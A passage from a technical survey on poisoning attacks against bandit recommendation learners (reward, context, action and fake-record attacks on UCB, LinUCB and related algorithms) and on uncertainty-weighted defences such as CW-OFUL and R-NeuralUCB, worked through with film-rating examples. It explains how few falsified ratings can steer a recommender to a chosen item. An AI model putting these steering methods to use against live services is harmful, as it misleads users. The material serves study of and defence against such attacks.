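The falsifier in the earlier example only wanted to hide one film. Most proofs about attacks concern a more ambitious attacker, who picks one arm, the *target*, and wants the learner to show it in nearly every round, even if users dislike it. An attack succeeds if, as the horizon $T$ grows, the share of rounds in which the learner shows any other arm shrinks to zero and the attacker's total falsification grows more slowly than $T$. The second condition rules out the trivial case in which the attacker makes a film look best by rewriting every rating.

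### Why a good learner is cheap to steer

Jun and colleagues begin with an attacker who knows every arm's true average. Suppose the service has only the drama (average 0.8) and the western (average 0.3), and the attacker wants the learner to show the western. Whenever the learner shows the drama, the attacker subtracts 0.6 from the rating, so the learner records 0.2. The attacker leaves the western's ratings unchanged. For simplicity, ratings have no random variation, and the learner uses the UCB rule with the bonus $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N}$ and $\sigma=0.1$.

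1. In the ratings that the learner receives, the western is the better film, by 0.3 to 0.2.
2. The learner can show the drama in round $t$ only if $0.2+0.3\sqrt{\log t/N}$ is above 0.3, where $N$ counts the drama's ratings so far. That requires $N < 9\log t$.
3. Over a million rounds, the learner therefore shows the drama at most 125 times and the western in all other rounds.
4. The attacker pays only when the drama appears, so the whole attack costs at most $125\times0.6=75$. Over ten million rounds the limit rises to 146 showings and a cost of 88.

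The argument relies only on UCB rarely showing the worse film. Jun and colleagues prove the same for any learner whose regret grows like $\log T$: the attacker's expected total change to the rewards is at most of the order of $\log T$ times the sum, over the other arms, of the amount subtracted each time that arm is shown. A better learner can be steered with a smaller total change, because it shifts away from the drama sooner.

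To keep the total change to the ratings small, the attacker has to lower the rivals' ratings rather than raise the target's. Adding 0.6 to each of the western's ratings would also put it ahead, but the attacker would then have to alter a rating in nearly every round, and the changes would total about 600,000 over a million rounds. Making each change larger can also reduce the total. If the attacker turns each of the drama's ratings into 0, the learner shows the drama at most 14 times in a million rounds, and the total change drops from 75 to about 11.

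For an attacker who has to estimate the true averages, Jun and colleagues designed an attack that leaves each arm's first rating alone. After that, whenever the learner shows an arm $i$ other than the target $K$, the attacker lowers the rating just enough to make the recorded averages satisfy

$$\hat\mu_i \le \hat\mu_K - 2\beta(N_K) - \Delta_0, \qquad \beta(N)=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}\log\frac{\pi^2KN^2}{3\delta}}.$$

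Here $K$ is also the number of arms, $\beta(N)$ is the margin of error for an average of $N$ ratings, $\delta$ is the accepted probability that some average falls outside its margin, and $\Delta_0$ is an extra gap that the attacker chooses. While all averages stay within their margins, the target's average can't later fall by more than $2\beta(N_K)$, so a gap of at least $\Delta_0$ remains. The learner returns to arm $i$ only when that arm's bonus exceeds $\Delta_0$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner therefore chooses each non-target arm at most $2+9(\sigma/\Delta_0)^2\log T$ times and the target in all remaining rounds. The attacker's total change to the ratings again grows like $\log T$. If the attacker knows $T$ in advance and sets $\Delta_0$ to about $\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, this total grows only like $\sqrt{\log T}$, apart from smaller factors.

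This theorem lets the attacker report any number as a rating, and the film example depends on that. With $\delta=0.05$ and $\Delta_0=0.1$, both films start with one honest rating and the learner shows the drama in round 3. The attacker has to bring the drama's average down to $-0.42$, which takes a rating of $-1.65$. That single rating keeps the drama away for more than 100,000 rounds, but any service that checks whether ratings lie between 0 and 1 would reject it. (The attacker with known averages stayed within the scale.)

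Jun and colleagues also attack $\epsilon$-greedy, a learner that picks an arm at random with probability $\epsilon_t$ in round $t$ and otherwise shows the arm with the best average. The attacker can't influence the random picks and has to falsify the feedback whenever one lands on an arm other than the target. The total amount of falsification grows logarithmically with $T$ if $\epsilon_t$ falls like $1/t$. If $\epsilon_t$ stayed constant, it would grow in proportion to $T$, but the learner's regret would also grow that fast without any attack.

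In simulations with two arms, the attacked UCB learner chose the worse arm in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without an attack.

### Linear contextual learners

In a contextual bandit, the attacker has to make the target arm look best for every user, including users who haven't appeared yet. Garcelon and colleagues do this by replacing the reward of every other arm with random noise around zero. They give each arm its own coefficients, as in LinUCB, and assume that every arm's expected reward is above zero for every user. The attack effectively sets the other arms' coefficients to zero, so the target then has the highest expected reward for every user.

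This works against any learner whose regret on such problems grows more slowly than $T$. If that regret is at most $f(T)$ and the target's expected reward exceeds every other arm's by at least $\Delta$, the learner shows other arms at most $f(T)/\Delta$ times, and the attack cost in each of those rounds is bounded. For a learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$, this argument gives a total cost of order $\sqrt T$.

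A closer analysis of LinUCB gives a much smaller bound on the attack's cost. The paper's abstract gives this cost as logarithmic, but the bound in the paper grows like $\log^2T$, so going from a million rounds to a trillion roughly quadruples it. Garcelon and colleagues say that a different reward attack, built only for LinUCB, has a cost of order $\log T$. In their tests on MovieLens film ratings, LinUCB showed the target about 25,000 times in a million rounds without an attack and about 945,000 times under an attack that lowered rewards only as far as necessary.

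The context attack needs a different proof because the attacker does not change the rewards. The attacker must know LinUCB's current state and a number $\nu$ such that some target arm earns at least $\nu$ from every user. When LinUCB is about to choose another arm, the attacker multiplies the context by $\alpha=2/\nu$. This multiplies all of LinUCB's scores by the same factor, so LinUCB still chooses the arm the attacker predicted. As in the first section's example, the enlarged context shrinks that arm's fitted coefficients, here by a factor of $\alpha$. The arm's bonus shrinks by the same factor.

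If the western is the target and $\nu=0.3$, the factor is 6.7, and the drama's estimate at its true context settles near $0.8/6.7=0.12$, well below 0.3. In general, LinUCB chooses a non-target arm only if the arm's score without the stretching would be at least $\alpha\nu=2$. True rewards never exceed 1, so the learner must be very uncertain about the arm, which happens only a limited number of times. The bounds on the number of these choices and on the attack cost both grow like $\log^3T$.

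The proof also needs honest contexts to be short, at most $\nu/2$ times the maximum length that the learner allows, so that the stretched ones stay within that maximum. In the example this is 15% of the maximum. The proof doesn't cover learners that choose at random, because the attacker has to know the choice in advance. Random choice limited the attack in some experiments but not in others. With 30% of the arms as targets, the attack raised LinUCB's share of target choices from 29% to 99% on artificial data. The share for linear Thompson sampling, which draws its coefficients at random, rose only from 27% to 31%. But on MovieLens and on Jester, a data set of joke ratings, the attacked Thompson learner also chose targets at least 97% of the time.

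### Swapped items and falsified logs

Jun and colleagues' argument also explains why the action attacks of Liu and Lai work. Suppose the attacker wants the learner to pick the comedy (0.6) and shows the western whenever the learner picks the drama. The learner then estimates the drama's reward as 0.3, the western's reward, so the comedy looks best. With the UCB rule above, the attacker has to make this swap at most 14 times in a million rounds. Swaps can't make the western look best, because they can at most make the drama look as bad as the western.

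*Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* treats learners that use contexts. One substitute item may not be enough to attack them. If each arm has its own coefficients and the attacker always swaps the drama for the western, the learner fits the western's coefficients to the drama. The target then beats the drama only for users who prefer the target to the western, so the attacker needs a substitute for each user it wants to reach that the user likes less than the target.

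Ma and colleagues studied a contextual learner that updates its policy periodically, so an attacker can change the log between updates and doesn't have to react in real time. The attack is simple against LinUCB because its estimates are linear in the recorded rewards. In the three-film example from the first section, the drama scored 1.10 and the comedy 0.95 after three honest ratings each. The comedy moves ahead if the changes to the six ratings add up to slightly more than 0.6, for instance if the attacker lowers each of the drama's ratings by a little over 0.1 and raises each of the comedy's by the same amount. These changes are hard to notice, but their effect is short-lived. Once the learner has shown the comedy a few times and updated, the comedy's bonus shrinks and the drama moves back ahead.

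Garcelon and colleagues prove that an attacker who rewrites $(K-1)d$ records in a single batch, where $K$ is the number of arms and $d$ is the number of features, can make LinUCB choose the target in every later round with high probability. That is 270 records for 10 arms and 30 features. However, with 30 features and a million rounds, the false contexts must have length greater than 5,000 when the longest genuine context has length 1, so a simple check on length would detect them.

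### Targets that geometry protects

So far, each arm has had its own coefficients, so a false rating for the drama changes only the drama's estimates. Many recommenders instead use one set of coefficients for all items and describe each item by its features. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) prove in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* that there are then some targets to which no attacker can steer the learner if the total size of the attacker's changes to the ratings grows more slowly than $T$.

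The arms in their three-arm example can represent three films, with the rewards scaled down. The first feature is a film's tone (positive for comic, negative for dark), and the second is its budget. The true coefficients are $\theta^*=(0.2,\,0.2)$.

| Film | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain film (target) | (0, 1) | 0.2 |
| Big comedy | (1, 2) | 0.6 |
| Big drama | (−1, 2) | 0.2 |

The features of the two big films add up to $(0,4)$, four times those of the plain film, so the learner's estimates for the big films add up to four times its estimate for the plain film, whatever coefficients it fits. Suppose an attack made the learner show the plain film almost always. Nearly all of that film's ratings would be honest, because the attacker can't falsify that many, and the learner's estimate for it would settle near 0.2. The estimates for the big films would then add up to about 0.8,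 so at least one of them would be about 0.4 or more. The learner would show that film instead, which contradicts the assumption.

If the service drops the big drama, the protection disappears, because the attacker can falsify the comedy's ratings as if the coefficients were $(-0.4,\,0.2)$. The plain film still earns 0.2, so its ratings need no change, and the comedy appears to earn 0.

The general test looks for false coefficients $\tilde\theta$ that leave the target's reward as it is and push every other arm below it. Writing $\tilde x$ for the target's features, the attacker solves

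$$\max_{\tilde\theta,\,\epsilon}\ \epsilon \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde x^\top\tilde\theta=\tilde x^\top\theta^*,\qquad x_a^\top\tilde\theta+\epsilon\le\tilde x^\top\theta^*\ \text{for all other arms } a,$$

with a limit on the length of $\tilde\theta$. An attack exists against every learner with sublinear regret if and only if the best $\epsilon$ is positive. In the three-film case, the second coefficient has to stay at 0.2, and the best choice for the first is 0, which gives $\epsilon=-0.2$.

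This protects particular targets but doesn't stop an attacker from harming users. In the same example, the big drama is attackable because the coefficients $(-0.1,\,0.05)$ leave its reward at 0.2 while lowering the plain film's to 0.05 and the comedy's to 0. An attacker who can't promote the plain film can promote the drama instead, and viewers lose 0.4 per round compared with the comedy. The result also covers only a fixed set of arms, whereas a recommender's catalogue changes.

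Garcelon and colleagues found a related limit for an attacker who can alter the context of only one user. LinUCB keeps a set of plausible coefficient vectors for each arm. The attacker can make LinUCB choose the target in a given round exactly when some vector in the target's set lies outside the convex hull of the other arms' sets (the smallest convex region containing them all). Otherwise, no context, real or false, gives the target the highest score. This hardly restricted the attacker on the MovieLens and Jester data, where the attack succeeded in more than 99.9% of rounds. It succeeded in 88% of rounds on artificial data, where more of the arms' coefficient vectors lay inside the hull of the others. The attacker has to alter the context again at every visit, so the total amount of alteration grew in proportion to $T$.

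### An attacker who can only add records

In the fake-account model of Zeng and colleagues, the attacker can't erase an honest rating and can only dilute it.

Their basic attack on UCB waits until a non-target arm has about $\log T/\delta_0^2$ ratings, where the attacker chooses $\delta_0$. It then adds fake ratings at the lowest allowed value $r_{\min}$ until the arm's average falls to $\ell=\hat\mu_K-2\beta(N_K)-3\sigma\delta_0$. The number it needs is

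$$n_i=\frac{\hat\mu_i-\ell}{\ell-r_{\min}}\cdot\frac{\log T}{\delta_0^2}.$$

For a million rounds with $\sigma=0.1$ and $\delta_0=1$, the attacker waits for 14 ratings. Suppose the target is the comedy (0.6) and it has so many honest ratings that its margin of error hardly matters. Then $\ell=0.3$, and the attacker needs 24 zeros to hide the drama (0.8), or 70 fake ratings if it uses a more natural mixture that averages 0.2. The formula has no solution if the lowest believable rating is above $\ell$.

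The theorem's number is cautious. The drama's return depends on when its bonus closes the gap to 0.6, and a few extra records delay that enormously:

| Fake zeros added to 14 honest ratings of 0.8 | Drama's average | Drama returns after about |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 115 rounds |
| 12 | 0.43 | 3,900 rounds |
| 15 | 0.39 | 2.5 million rounds |

Rounds are counted from the start of learning, so ten zeros would probably achieve nothing, while fifteen would hide the film for the whole run. This matters for a second version of the attack, which spreads the fake ratings over small batches to avoid attention. The attacker has to time each batch so that the learner doesn't return to the film before the next one. When such a schedule exists, it needs no more fake data than a single large batch. Against UCB, the amount of fake data is logarithmic for both versions, whether measured by the number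 of fake records or by their total distance from the true averages.

The proofs assume that $r_{\min}$ lies below the target's true average by at least $3\beta(1)+3\sigma\delta_0$. In the paper's test on MovieLens, with ten films, $\sigma=0.5$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\delta_0=0.2$, this required gap is 5.7, which is impossible if ratings lie between 0 and 1. The test therefore relies on a weaker condition that the attacker checks at the time of the injection, when the target has enough ratings for a much smaller margin of error. Even so, at these settings the target's average must be above 0.3, and a film with an average of 0.5 first needs about 1,000 honest ratings. Zeng and colleagues cite a later preprint, by some of the same researchers, in which an attack on stored data succeeds even if the target's average is at the bottom of the scale.

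Over a million rounds, the attack made the learner show the least popular of the ten films 99.68% of the time. Most of the remaining rounds were the waiting period, since collecting 346 honest ratings for each of the nine other films takes 3,114 rounds. When the attacker added the same fake ratings at random times, the learner showed the film only 0.02% of the time, so the attack's success depended almost entirely on timing. In an artificial test with less noise, an average of 18 fake records was enough to make Thompson sampling pick the attacker's target 99.99% of the time.

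Honest ratings that the learner didn't ask for can weaken the attack. The proofs assume that a hidden film gets no new ratings, but on a real service people may search for it and rate it anyway. If such ratings arrive at a steady rate, the attacker may have to keep adding fake ones, and the total number of fake ratings may grow in proportion to $T$.

### Which learners the theorems cover

| Attack | Learners covered | Growth of the cost | Main conditions |
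|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues, rewards | UCB and $\epsilon$-greedy, without contexts | $\log T$ | No limit on false ratings; $\epsilon_t$ falls like $1/t$ |
| Garcelon and colleagues, rewards | Any linear contextual learner with sublinear regret | Slower than $T$; $\log^2T$ for LinUCB | Separate coefficients for each arm; positive rewards |
| Garcelon and colleagues, contexts | LinUCB | $\log^3T$ | Attacker knows the learner's state; short contexts |
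| Wang and colleagues, rewards | LinUCB and Robust Phase Elimination | Slower than $T$ | Shared coefficients; target passes the geometric test |
| Zeng and colleagues, added records | UCB, Thompson sampling and $\epsilon$-greedy, without contexts | $\log T$ for UCB | Lowest rating far enough below the target's average |

None of these theorems is stated specifically for a neural learner. The proof of Garcelon and colleagues' general result would also apply to NeuralUCB if NeuralUCB's regret on the falsified rewards grew more slowly than $T$. Deb and colleagues' objection to NeuralUCB's regret bound therefore affects this proof too. A bound that grows as fast as $T$ can't show that the learner will settle on the target, although an attack may still succeed without a proof.

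Geometric protection is also unlikely to help a very wide network. It requires one arm's features to be a combination of the others', as in the three-film example, but NeuralUCB's theory requires every eigenvalue of the kernel matrix $H$ to be positive, which means that no context's gradient is a combination of the others'. An attacker could then leave the target's reward unchanged and freely choose false rewards for all other arms. The network might need large weight changes to fit these rewards, which would weaken its regret bound and make it harder to predict how much false feedback the attack needs.

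Robust Phase Elimination, from Bogunovic and colleagues, is the only learner in the table with a defence against corrupted rewards. Wang and colleagues prove that an attacker can still steer it towards an attackable target with total corruption that grows more slowly than $T$, though the defence increases the corruption needed. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021) gives the learner's regret as $\tilde O(\sqrt{dT}+Cd^{3/2}+C^2)$, where $C$ is the total corruption. This regret stays sublinear as long as $C$ grows sufficiently more slowly than $\sqrt T$, so an attacker who wants the learner to show a poor target in almost every round needs total corruption of roughly $\sqrt T$ or more. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 over a million rounds, compared with 14 for an attack whose total corruption grows like $\log T$.

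Zhao and colleagues cite the logarithmic attacks as a challenge for anyone designing a robust contextual learner. The regret of their own algorithm is sublinear if the corruption grows more slowly than $T^{1/4}$, which is about 32 for a million rounds. This guarantee doesn't apply to the attack on the drama, even though a logarithm grows more slowly than $T^{1/4}$, because they measure corruption by the stricter $C'$, which includes changes the adversary prepares but doesn't use. By that measure, the attack's corruption is 600,000 instead of at most 75.

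Garcelon and colleagues also attack Exp4, a learner that does not assume rewards follow a fixed pattern. Exp4 takes advice from a set of experts, which are fixed rules for choosing an arm, and learns which of them earns the most. Garcelon and colleagues prove that the attacker can steer it at a cost of order $\sqrt T$ if one of the experts nearly always recommends the target. Exp4's guarantee does not prevent this because it covers only the rewards Exp4 receives, and the target is the best choice under those rewards.

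## Defences that give suspect rewards less weight

The attacks in the previous section need few false ratings because an ordinary learner gives every rating full weight, even when it has almost no data on the item. Three false zeros can remove a new film from the recommendations, but they barely change the estimate for a film with hundreds of ratings. Several defences therefore give a rating less weight if the learner's estimate for the film was uncertain when it recommended the film, since that is when a false rating could do the most damage. They discount honest ratings as well as false ones because they don't try to tell them apart.

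### Noise weights and random levels

An earlier algorithm by Zhao and colleagues also uses weighted regression, but to handle noise that varies between ratings. It divides each squared error by the variance of that rating's noise, so an erratic viewer's ratings count for less. If the noise variance is equal, a false rating of a new film gets the same weight as a false rating of a familiar one.

The algorithm protects against corruption by running many estimators side by side. It assigns each round at random to a *level*: level 2 with probability 1/4, level 3 with probability 1/8, and so on, and level 1 with the remaining probability. A run of a million rounds has 21 levels. The algorithm fits each level's coefficients to the rounds assigned to that level, and uses the level drawn in a round to choose the film.

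Suppose the attacker's changes add up to 1,000. Level 10 receives about one round in 1,024, so it receives about one unit of corruption on average. Its estimate is nearly clean, but it learns slowly and is rarely used to choose. Level 1 receives half of the rounds and half of the corruption. Each level $\ell$ therefore also checks its coefficients against an estimate from all rounds, with a margin wide enough for corruption of $2^\ell$. The scheme works only if the attacker must commit before the draw, so Zhao and colleagues measure corruption by $C'$.

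### How CW-OFUL weighs a rating

CW-OFUL, by He and colleagues, makes the weight depend on the context. It extends OFUL, a linear UCB learner much like LinUCB but with one coefficient vector for all items. Let $u_t$ be the learner's uncertainty about the film it shows in round $t$, meaning the exploration bonus without its constant:

$$u_t=\sqrt{x_t^\top A_t^{-1}x_t}, \qquad w_t=\min\{1,\ \alpha/u_t\}.$$

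The number $w_t$ is the *uncertainty weight* of that round's rating. Below the threshold $\alpha$, uncertainty has no effect and the rating counts in full. Above it, the weight falls in proportion. The weights enter both parts of the ridge regression:

$$A_t=\lambda I+\sum_{i<t}w_i x_i x_i^\top,\qquad \hat\theta_t=A_t^{-1}\sum_{i<t}w_i r_i x_i.$$

The learner then shows the film with the highest $x^\top\hat\theta_t+\beta\sqrt{x^\top A_t^{-1}x}$, where $\beta$ is the exploration constant ($\alpha$ in LinUCB). If the threshold is very large, every weight is 1 and CW-OFUL becomes OFUL.

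Uncertainty about a film therefore makes the learner more likely to choose it, but also makes the learner give the resulting rating less weight.

In the film example, suppose each film has its own feature, with $\lambda=1$ and $\alpha=0.2$. If a film's past ratings have a total weight of $W$, the uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{1+W}$. A new film has an uncertainty of 1, so its first rating gets a weight of 0.2. The weights then rise slowly, and the 42nd rating is the first to count in full. The first 41 together count as much as 24 full-weight ratings.

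### Why the weights cap the pull of each false rating

If an attacker changes the $i$-th reward by $c_i$ for each $i$, the weighted estimate for a context $x$ moves by $\sum_i w_i c_i\,x^\top A_t^{-1}x_i$. We write $u(x)$ for the current uncertainty at $x$.

1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|x^\top A_t^{-1}x_i|$ is at most $u(x)\,u(x_i)$.
2. The matrix $A_t$ only grows, so the present uncertainty $u(x_i)$ is at most $u_i$, its value when the learner showed the item.
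3. The weight was chosen so that $w_i u_i\le\alpha$.
4. One false rating therefore moves the estimate by at most $\alpha|c_i|\,u(x)$, and all of them together by at most $\alpha C\,u(x)$.

The bonus is $\beta\,u(x)$, so adding $\alpha C$ to $\beta$ makes the bonus large enough to cover the largest error the attacker can cause. Without weights, $u_i$ can be as large as $1/\sqrt\lambda$ for contexts of length 1, so $\beta$ has to grow by $C/\sqrt\lambda$. Earlier algorithms increased $\beta$ by this amount, and the larger bonus made them explore far too much.

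The next table compares one false rating, 0 in place of 0.8, on a new film and on a film with 100 ratings.

| | New film | Film with 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty before the rating | 1 | 0.109 |
| Weight | 0.2 | 1 |
| Weight × uncertainty × change (cap: 0.16) | 0.16 | 0.087 |
| Shift in the film's estimate | −0.133 | −0.0094 |
| Shift without weights | −0.400 | −0.0078 |

The weights cut the damage to the new film by two thirds. They leave the familiar film slightly worse off, because its early honest ratings now count for less and the late false one counts in full.

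Under CW-OFUL, the three false zeros from the first section no longer remove the drama permanently. With $\beta=1$ as before, the drama's score falls only to 0.78, so the learner tries it again in round 53, and honest ratings then raise its score. Until then, the drama's only ratings are the false zeros, so its estimate is zero with or without weights. The weights help because discounted ratings shrink the exploration bonus more slowly. Part of CW-OFUL's protection is therefore extra exploration, which LinUCB can also get from a larger $\beta$.

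### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold limits the effect of false ratings more tightly but also discounts more honest ones. When the corruption level $C$ is known, He and colleagues set $\alpha=(R\sqrt d+\sqrt\lambda S)/C$, where $R$ measures the noise, $d$ is the number of features and $S$ is an upper bound on the length of the true coefficient vector. This makes the allowance for corruption in $\beta$ about as large as the allowance for noise.

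The discounting adds a bounded amount of regret. In every discounted round $w_tu_t=\alpha$, so $u_t=w_tu_t^2/\alpha$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the sum of all $w_tu_t^2$ is at most of order $d$, so the uncertainties in discounted rounds add up to at most order $d/\alpha$. This total gives rise to the corruption term in the algorithm's regret bound.

A service that doesn't know $C$ has to guess it, and He and colleagues suggest $\sqrt T$. The guarantee no longer holds if the true corruption is larger than the guess. With 16 features, $R=0.5$, $S=1$ and their choice of $\lambda=R^2/S^2$, the threshold is $2.5/C$. Over a million rounds, the guess is 1,000 and the threshold is 0.0025. If each film has its own feature, a thousand ratings of one film count about as much as three ratings at full weight. Few services could learn that slowly, so in practice the threshold has to be tuned.

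### Rewards that are not linear

CW-OFUL's uncertainty formula assumes linear rewards. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, replace it with a comparison between functions. Their learner keeps a set of reward functions $f$ that fit the past ratings almost as well as the best fit $\hat f$. It then looks for the function in this set that disagrees most with $\hat f$ about the present film, relative to how much the two disagree about past films:

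$$u_t=\sup_{f}\frac{|f(x_t)-\hat f(x_t)|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_{s<t}w_s\left(f(x_s)-\hat f(x_s)\right)^2}}.$$

The weight is again $\min\{1,\alpha/u_t\}$. Suppose the alternative to $\hat f$ that gives the largest uncertainty differs from it by 0.1 on each of 25 past ratings with full weight and by 0.5 on a new film. With $\lambda=1$, the uncertainty $u_t$ is $0.5/\sqrt{1.25}=0.45$, so a threshold of $\alpha=0.2$ gives the new film's rating a weight of 0.45. If the two differ by only 0.1 on the film, the uncertainty is 0.09 and the rating gets full weight.

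Dividing a linear function by a constant gives another linear function, so weights fit easily into the linear theory. With a more general set of functions, the result may fall outside the set. In their proof, Ye and colleagues therefore sort the ratings into groups with similar uncertainty, within which the weights nearly cancel. Their regret bound replaces the number of features with the *eluder dimension*, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of items in which the earlier rewards never determine the next one.

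Their definition of corruption includes any gap between the true rewards and the best function in the learner's set, whether an attacker or a poor model causes it. He et al. make the same point about linear models. If the model is wrong by up to 0.01 in every round, a million rounds contain up to 10,000 units of corruption without any attacker.

The most extreme rival is simple to find for linear functions, but there is no comparable formula for neural networks, so the neural defences use NeuralUCB's gradients instead.

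### NeuralUCB-WGD puts the weights into the training loss

Qi and colleagues propose two robust versions of NeuralUCB. The simpler one, NeuralUCB-WGD (for "weighted gradient descent"), uses CW-OFUL's weighting rule almost unchanged. The uncertainty $u_t$ is NeuralUCB's bonus without its constant, and the weight is $\min\{1,\alpha/u_t\}$. The algorithm multiplies both each past rating's squared error in the training loss and its contribution to the gradient matrix by the rating's weight. A false rating with a weight of 0.2 therefore contributes a fifth as much to the loss gradient at each training step as it would unweighted.

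One network still serves all films, and each rating keeps its initial weight. The theory sets the threshold $\alpha=1/C$, which requires knowing the corruption level $C$. In one of the paper's experiments $C$ was 2,000, which would make $\alpha$ 0.0005. Qi and colleagues instead tuned $\alpha$ among 0.2, 0.5 and 1, so the learner they tested discounted ratings far less than the one in their theorem.

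### R-NeuralUCB also looks at the candidate

R-NeuralUCB gives the same past rating different weights depending on which film the learner is scoring. The less familiar the film, the less the learner relies on past ratings and the closer it keeps the network to its untrained state, in which every estimate is zero.

The weights use two gradient matrices:

$$Z=\lambda I+\frac1m\sum_{\tau<t}g(x_\tau)g(x_\tau)^\top,\qquad Z^{(\kappa)}=\lambda I+\frac{\kappa^2}{m}\sum_{\tau<t}g(x_\tau)g(x_\tau)^\top,$$

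where $\kappa$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Each round then has five steps.

1. For each past rating $\tau$, the learner looks up $s_\tau$, its uncertainty about that film just before showing it, computed with $Z^{(\kappa)}$ as it stood then. It stores this number once and reuses it.
2. For each candidate $i$, it computes the present uncertainty $v_i=\sqrt{g(x_i)^\top (Z^{(\kappa)})^{-1}g(x_i)/m}$. It also finds $q$, the smallest value of $g(x)^\top Z^{-1}g(x)/m$ among all the candidates, which belongs to the most familiar one.
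3. The weight of past rating $\tau$ for candidate $i$ is
$$w_i^{(\tau)}=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\alpha\,q}{s_\tau\,v_i}\right\}.$$
4. The learner trains a separate set of parameters $\theta_i$ for each candidate on
$$L_i(\theta)=\frac12\sum_{\tau<t}w_i^{(\tau)}\left(f(x_\tau;\theta)-r_\tau\right)^2+\frac{m\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$
5. It shows the candidate with the highest score
$$U_i=f(x_i;\theta_i)+\gamma_i\sqrt{g(x_i;\theta_i)^\top Z_i^{-1}g(x_i;\theta_i)/m},$$
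where $Z_i$ is the gradient matrix with the weights $w_i^{(\tau)}$. The factor $\gamma_i$ follows NeuralUCB's formula with $Z_i$ in place of $Z$, apart from a constant.

The weights and the true uncertainties depend on each other, and computing the uncertainties with the matrix $Z^{(\kappa)}$ instead avoids this circular definition. The resulting uncertainties are never smaller than the true ones as long as no weight is below $\kappa^2$.

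The argument used for CW-OFUL then gives a different limit. In a very wide network, a false change $c_\tau$ moves candidate $i$'s estimate by at most $w_i^{(\tau)}|c_\tau|\,s_\tau v_i$, and the weight keeps this below $\alpha|c_\tau|\,q$. Summed over all false changes, the limit is $\alpha C q$, which is the same for every candidate. Adding it to every score wouldn't change which candidate scores highest, so R-NeuralUCB can leave it out of the bonus and doesn't need the value of $C$. The limit also shrinks as the learner becomes more certain about the most familiar candidate.

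### Two candidates worked through

Suppose the drama has gradient $(1,0)$ and the comedy has gradient $(0.6,0.8)$, both already divided by $\sqrt m$. The gradients stay fixed, as in a very wide network. Viewers have rated the drama 0.8 three times. The comedy has one rating, which an attacker has changed from 0.6 to 0. Let $\lambda=1$, $\alpha=1$ and $\kappa=0.5$.

The current uncertainties are $v=0.74$ for the drama and $v=0.84$ for the comedy. The smallest squared uncertainty, $q=0.237$, comes from the drama. When the learner scores the comedy, it gives the comedy's own false rating a weight of $0.237/(0.92\times0.84)=0.31$.

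| Past rating | $s_\tau$ | Weight when scoring the drama | Weight when scoring the comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drama, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Drama, 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Drama, 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Comedy, false 0 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

NeuralUCB-WGD with a threshold of 0.5 would give these ratings weights of 0.50, 0.61, 0.73 and 0.57, whichever film it was scoring.

Training on the weighted losses and using a constant $\gamma=0.5$ for both films gives these scores:

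| Candidate | Estimate | Bonus | Score | Score without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drama | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Comedy | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The learner correctly shows the drama with or without weights. With weights, the false zero lowers the comedy's estimate by 0.12 instead of 0.25, within the cap of $0.6\times0.237=0.14$. This leaves the comedy 0.14 behind the drama instead of 0.28, so the learner will return to it sooner. The weights also lower the drama's estimate, which is 0.39 after three honest ratings of 0.8, compared with 0.57 without weights.

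### One network per candidate per round

With 10 candidates and 10,000 rounds, R-NeuralUCB as written trains about 100,000 networks. Each network starts from the initial weights and trains on the whole history, so even one gradient-descent step per network requires processing individual ratings about 500 million times in total. The matrices also take more computation. NeuralUCB adds one gradient to its matrix per round, but R-NeuralUCB has to sum all past gradients again for each candidate because the weights on those gradients change.

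In their experiments, Qi and colleagues used a warm start. Training for each candidate starts from the parameters of the last film shown and takes a few steps on a small random batch of past ratings. The learner computes weights only for that batch. With 200 to 500 hidden units, the time per recommendation stayed fairly stable as the history grew, but at roughly a second on their hardware, it is still slow for a web page.

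The shortcut also changes the effect of low weights. In full training, they keep a network near its untrained state. The shortcut takes only a few steps from an already trained network, so low weights keep it near that starting point, including anything false it has already learned. Because the cap on false ratings relies on full training, it doesn't directly cover the version used in the experiments.

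### Preferences and lists

Some services ask viewers which of two films they prefer. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) applies a similar weight to these answers. It fits the coefficients by weighted maximum likelihood instead of least squares, because each answer is a choice rather than a number. It measures uncertainty for the difference between the two films' features, so two obscure films with nearly the same features have low uncertainty as a pair, and the answer can keep full weight. The paper suggests a threshold of $\sqrt d/C$, which is 0.04 for 16 features and 100 units of corruption.

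The cap also holds when a service shows several films at once and receives a rating for each, if the learner computes all the weights before it updates its matrix. Weight times uncertainty is then at most $\alpha$ when each rating arrives, and uncertainty doesn't grow afterwards, which is enough to guarantee the cap. If the service receives only one reward for the whole list, the weight has to apply to the list's combined features, and feedback on a familiar film is no longer separate from feedback on a new film beside it.

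### False ratings of familiar items keep their weight

None of the formulas for uncertainty weights includes the rating itself. If a film has a hundred ratings of 0.8, a new rating of 0 gets the same weight as another 0.8 would. A filter that compared ratings with each other might detect the difference.

If an attacker starts falsifying the drama's ratings after 100 honest ones, with $\beta=1$, it takes 54 false zeros to push the drama's score below 0.6 for an unweighted learner and 46 for CW-OFUL with $\alpha=0.2$. The defence makes this attack slightly easier because it reduces the weight of the honest early ratings but not of the false ones. The theoretical version compensates by adding $\alpha C$ to $\beta$, but a service that tunes $\beta$ on clean data loses that protection. An attacker with fake accounts can also rate a new film honestly until further ratings carry full weight, then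 start falsifying them.

In a network, ratings do affect later weights indirectly, and this can help the attacker. In the one-unit network from the second section, the false zero left the comedy with an uncertainty of 0.48 instead of 0.64. With a threshold of 0.2, NeuralUCB-WGD would then give the comedy's next rating a weight of 0.41 instead of 0.31.

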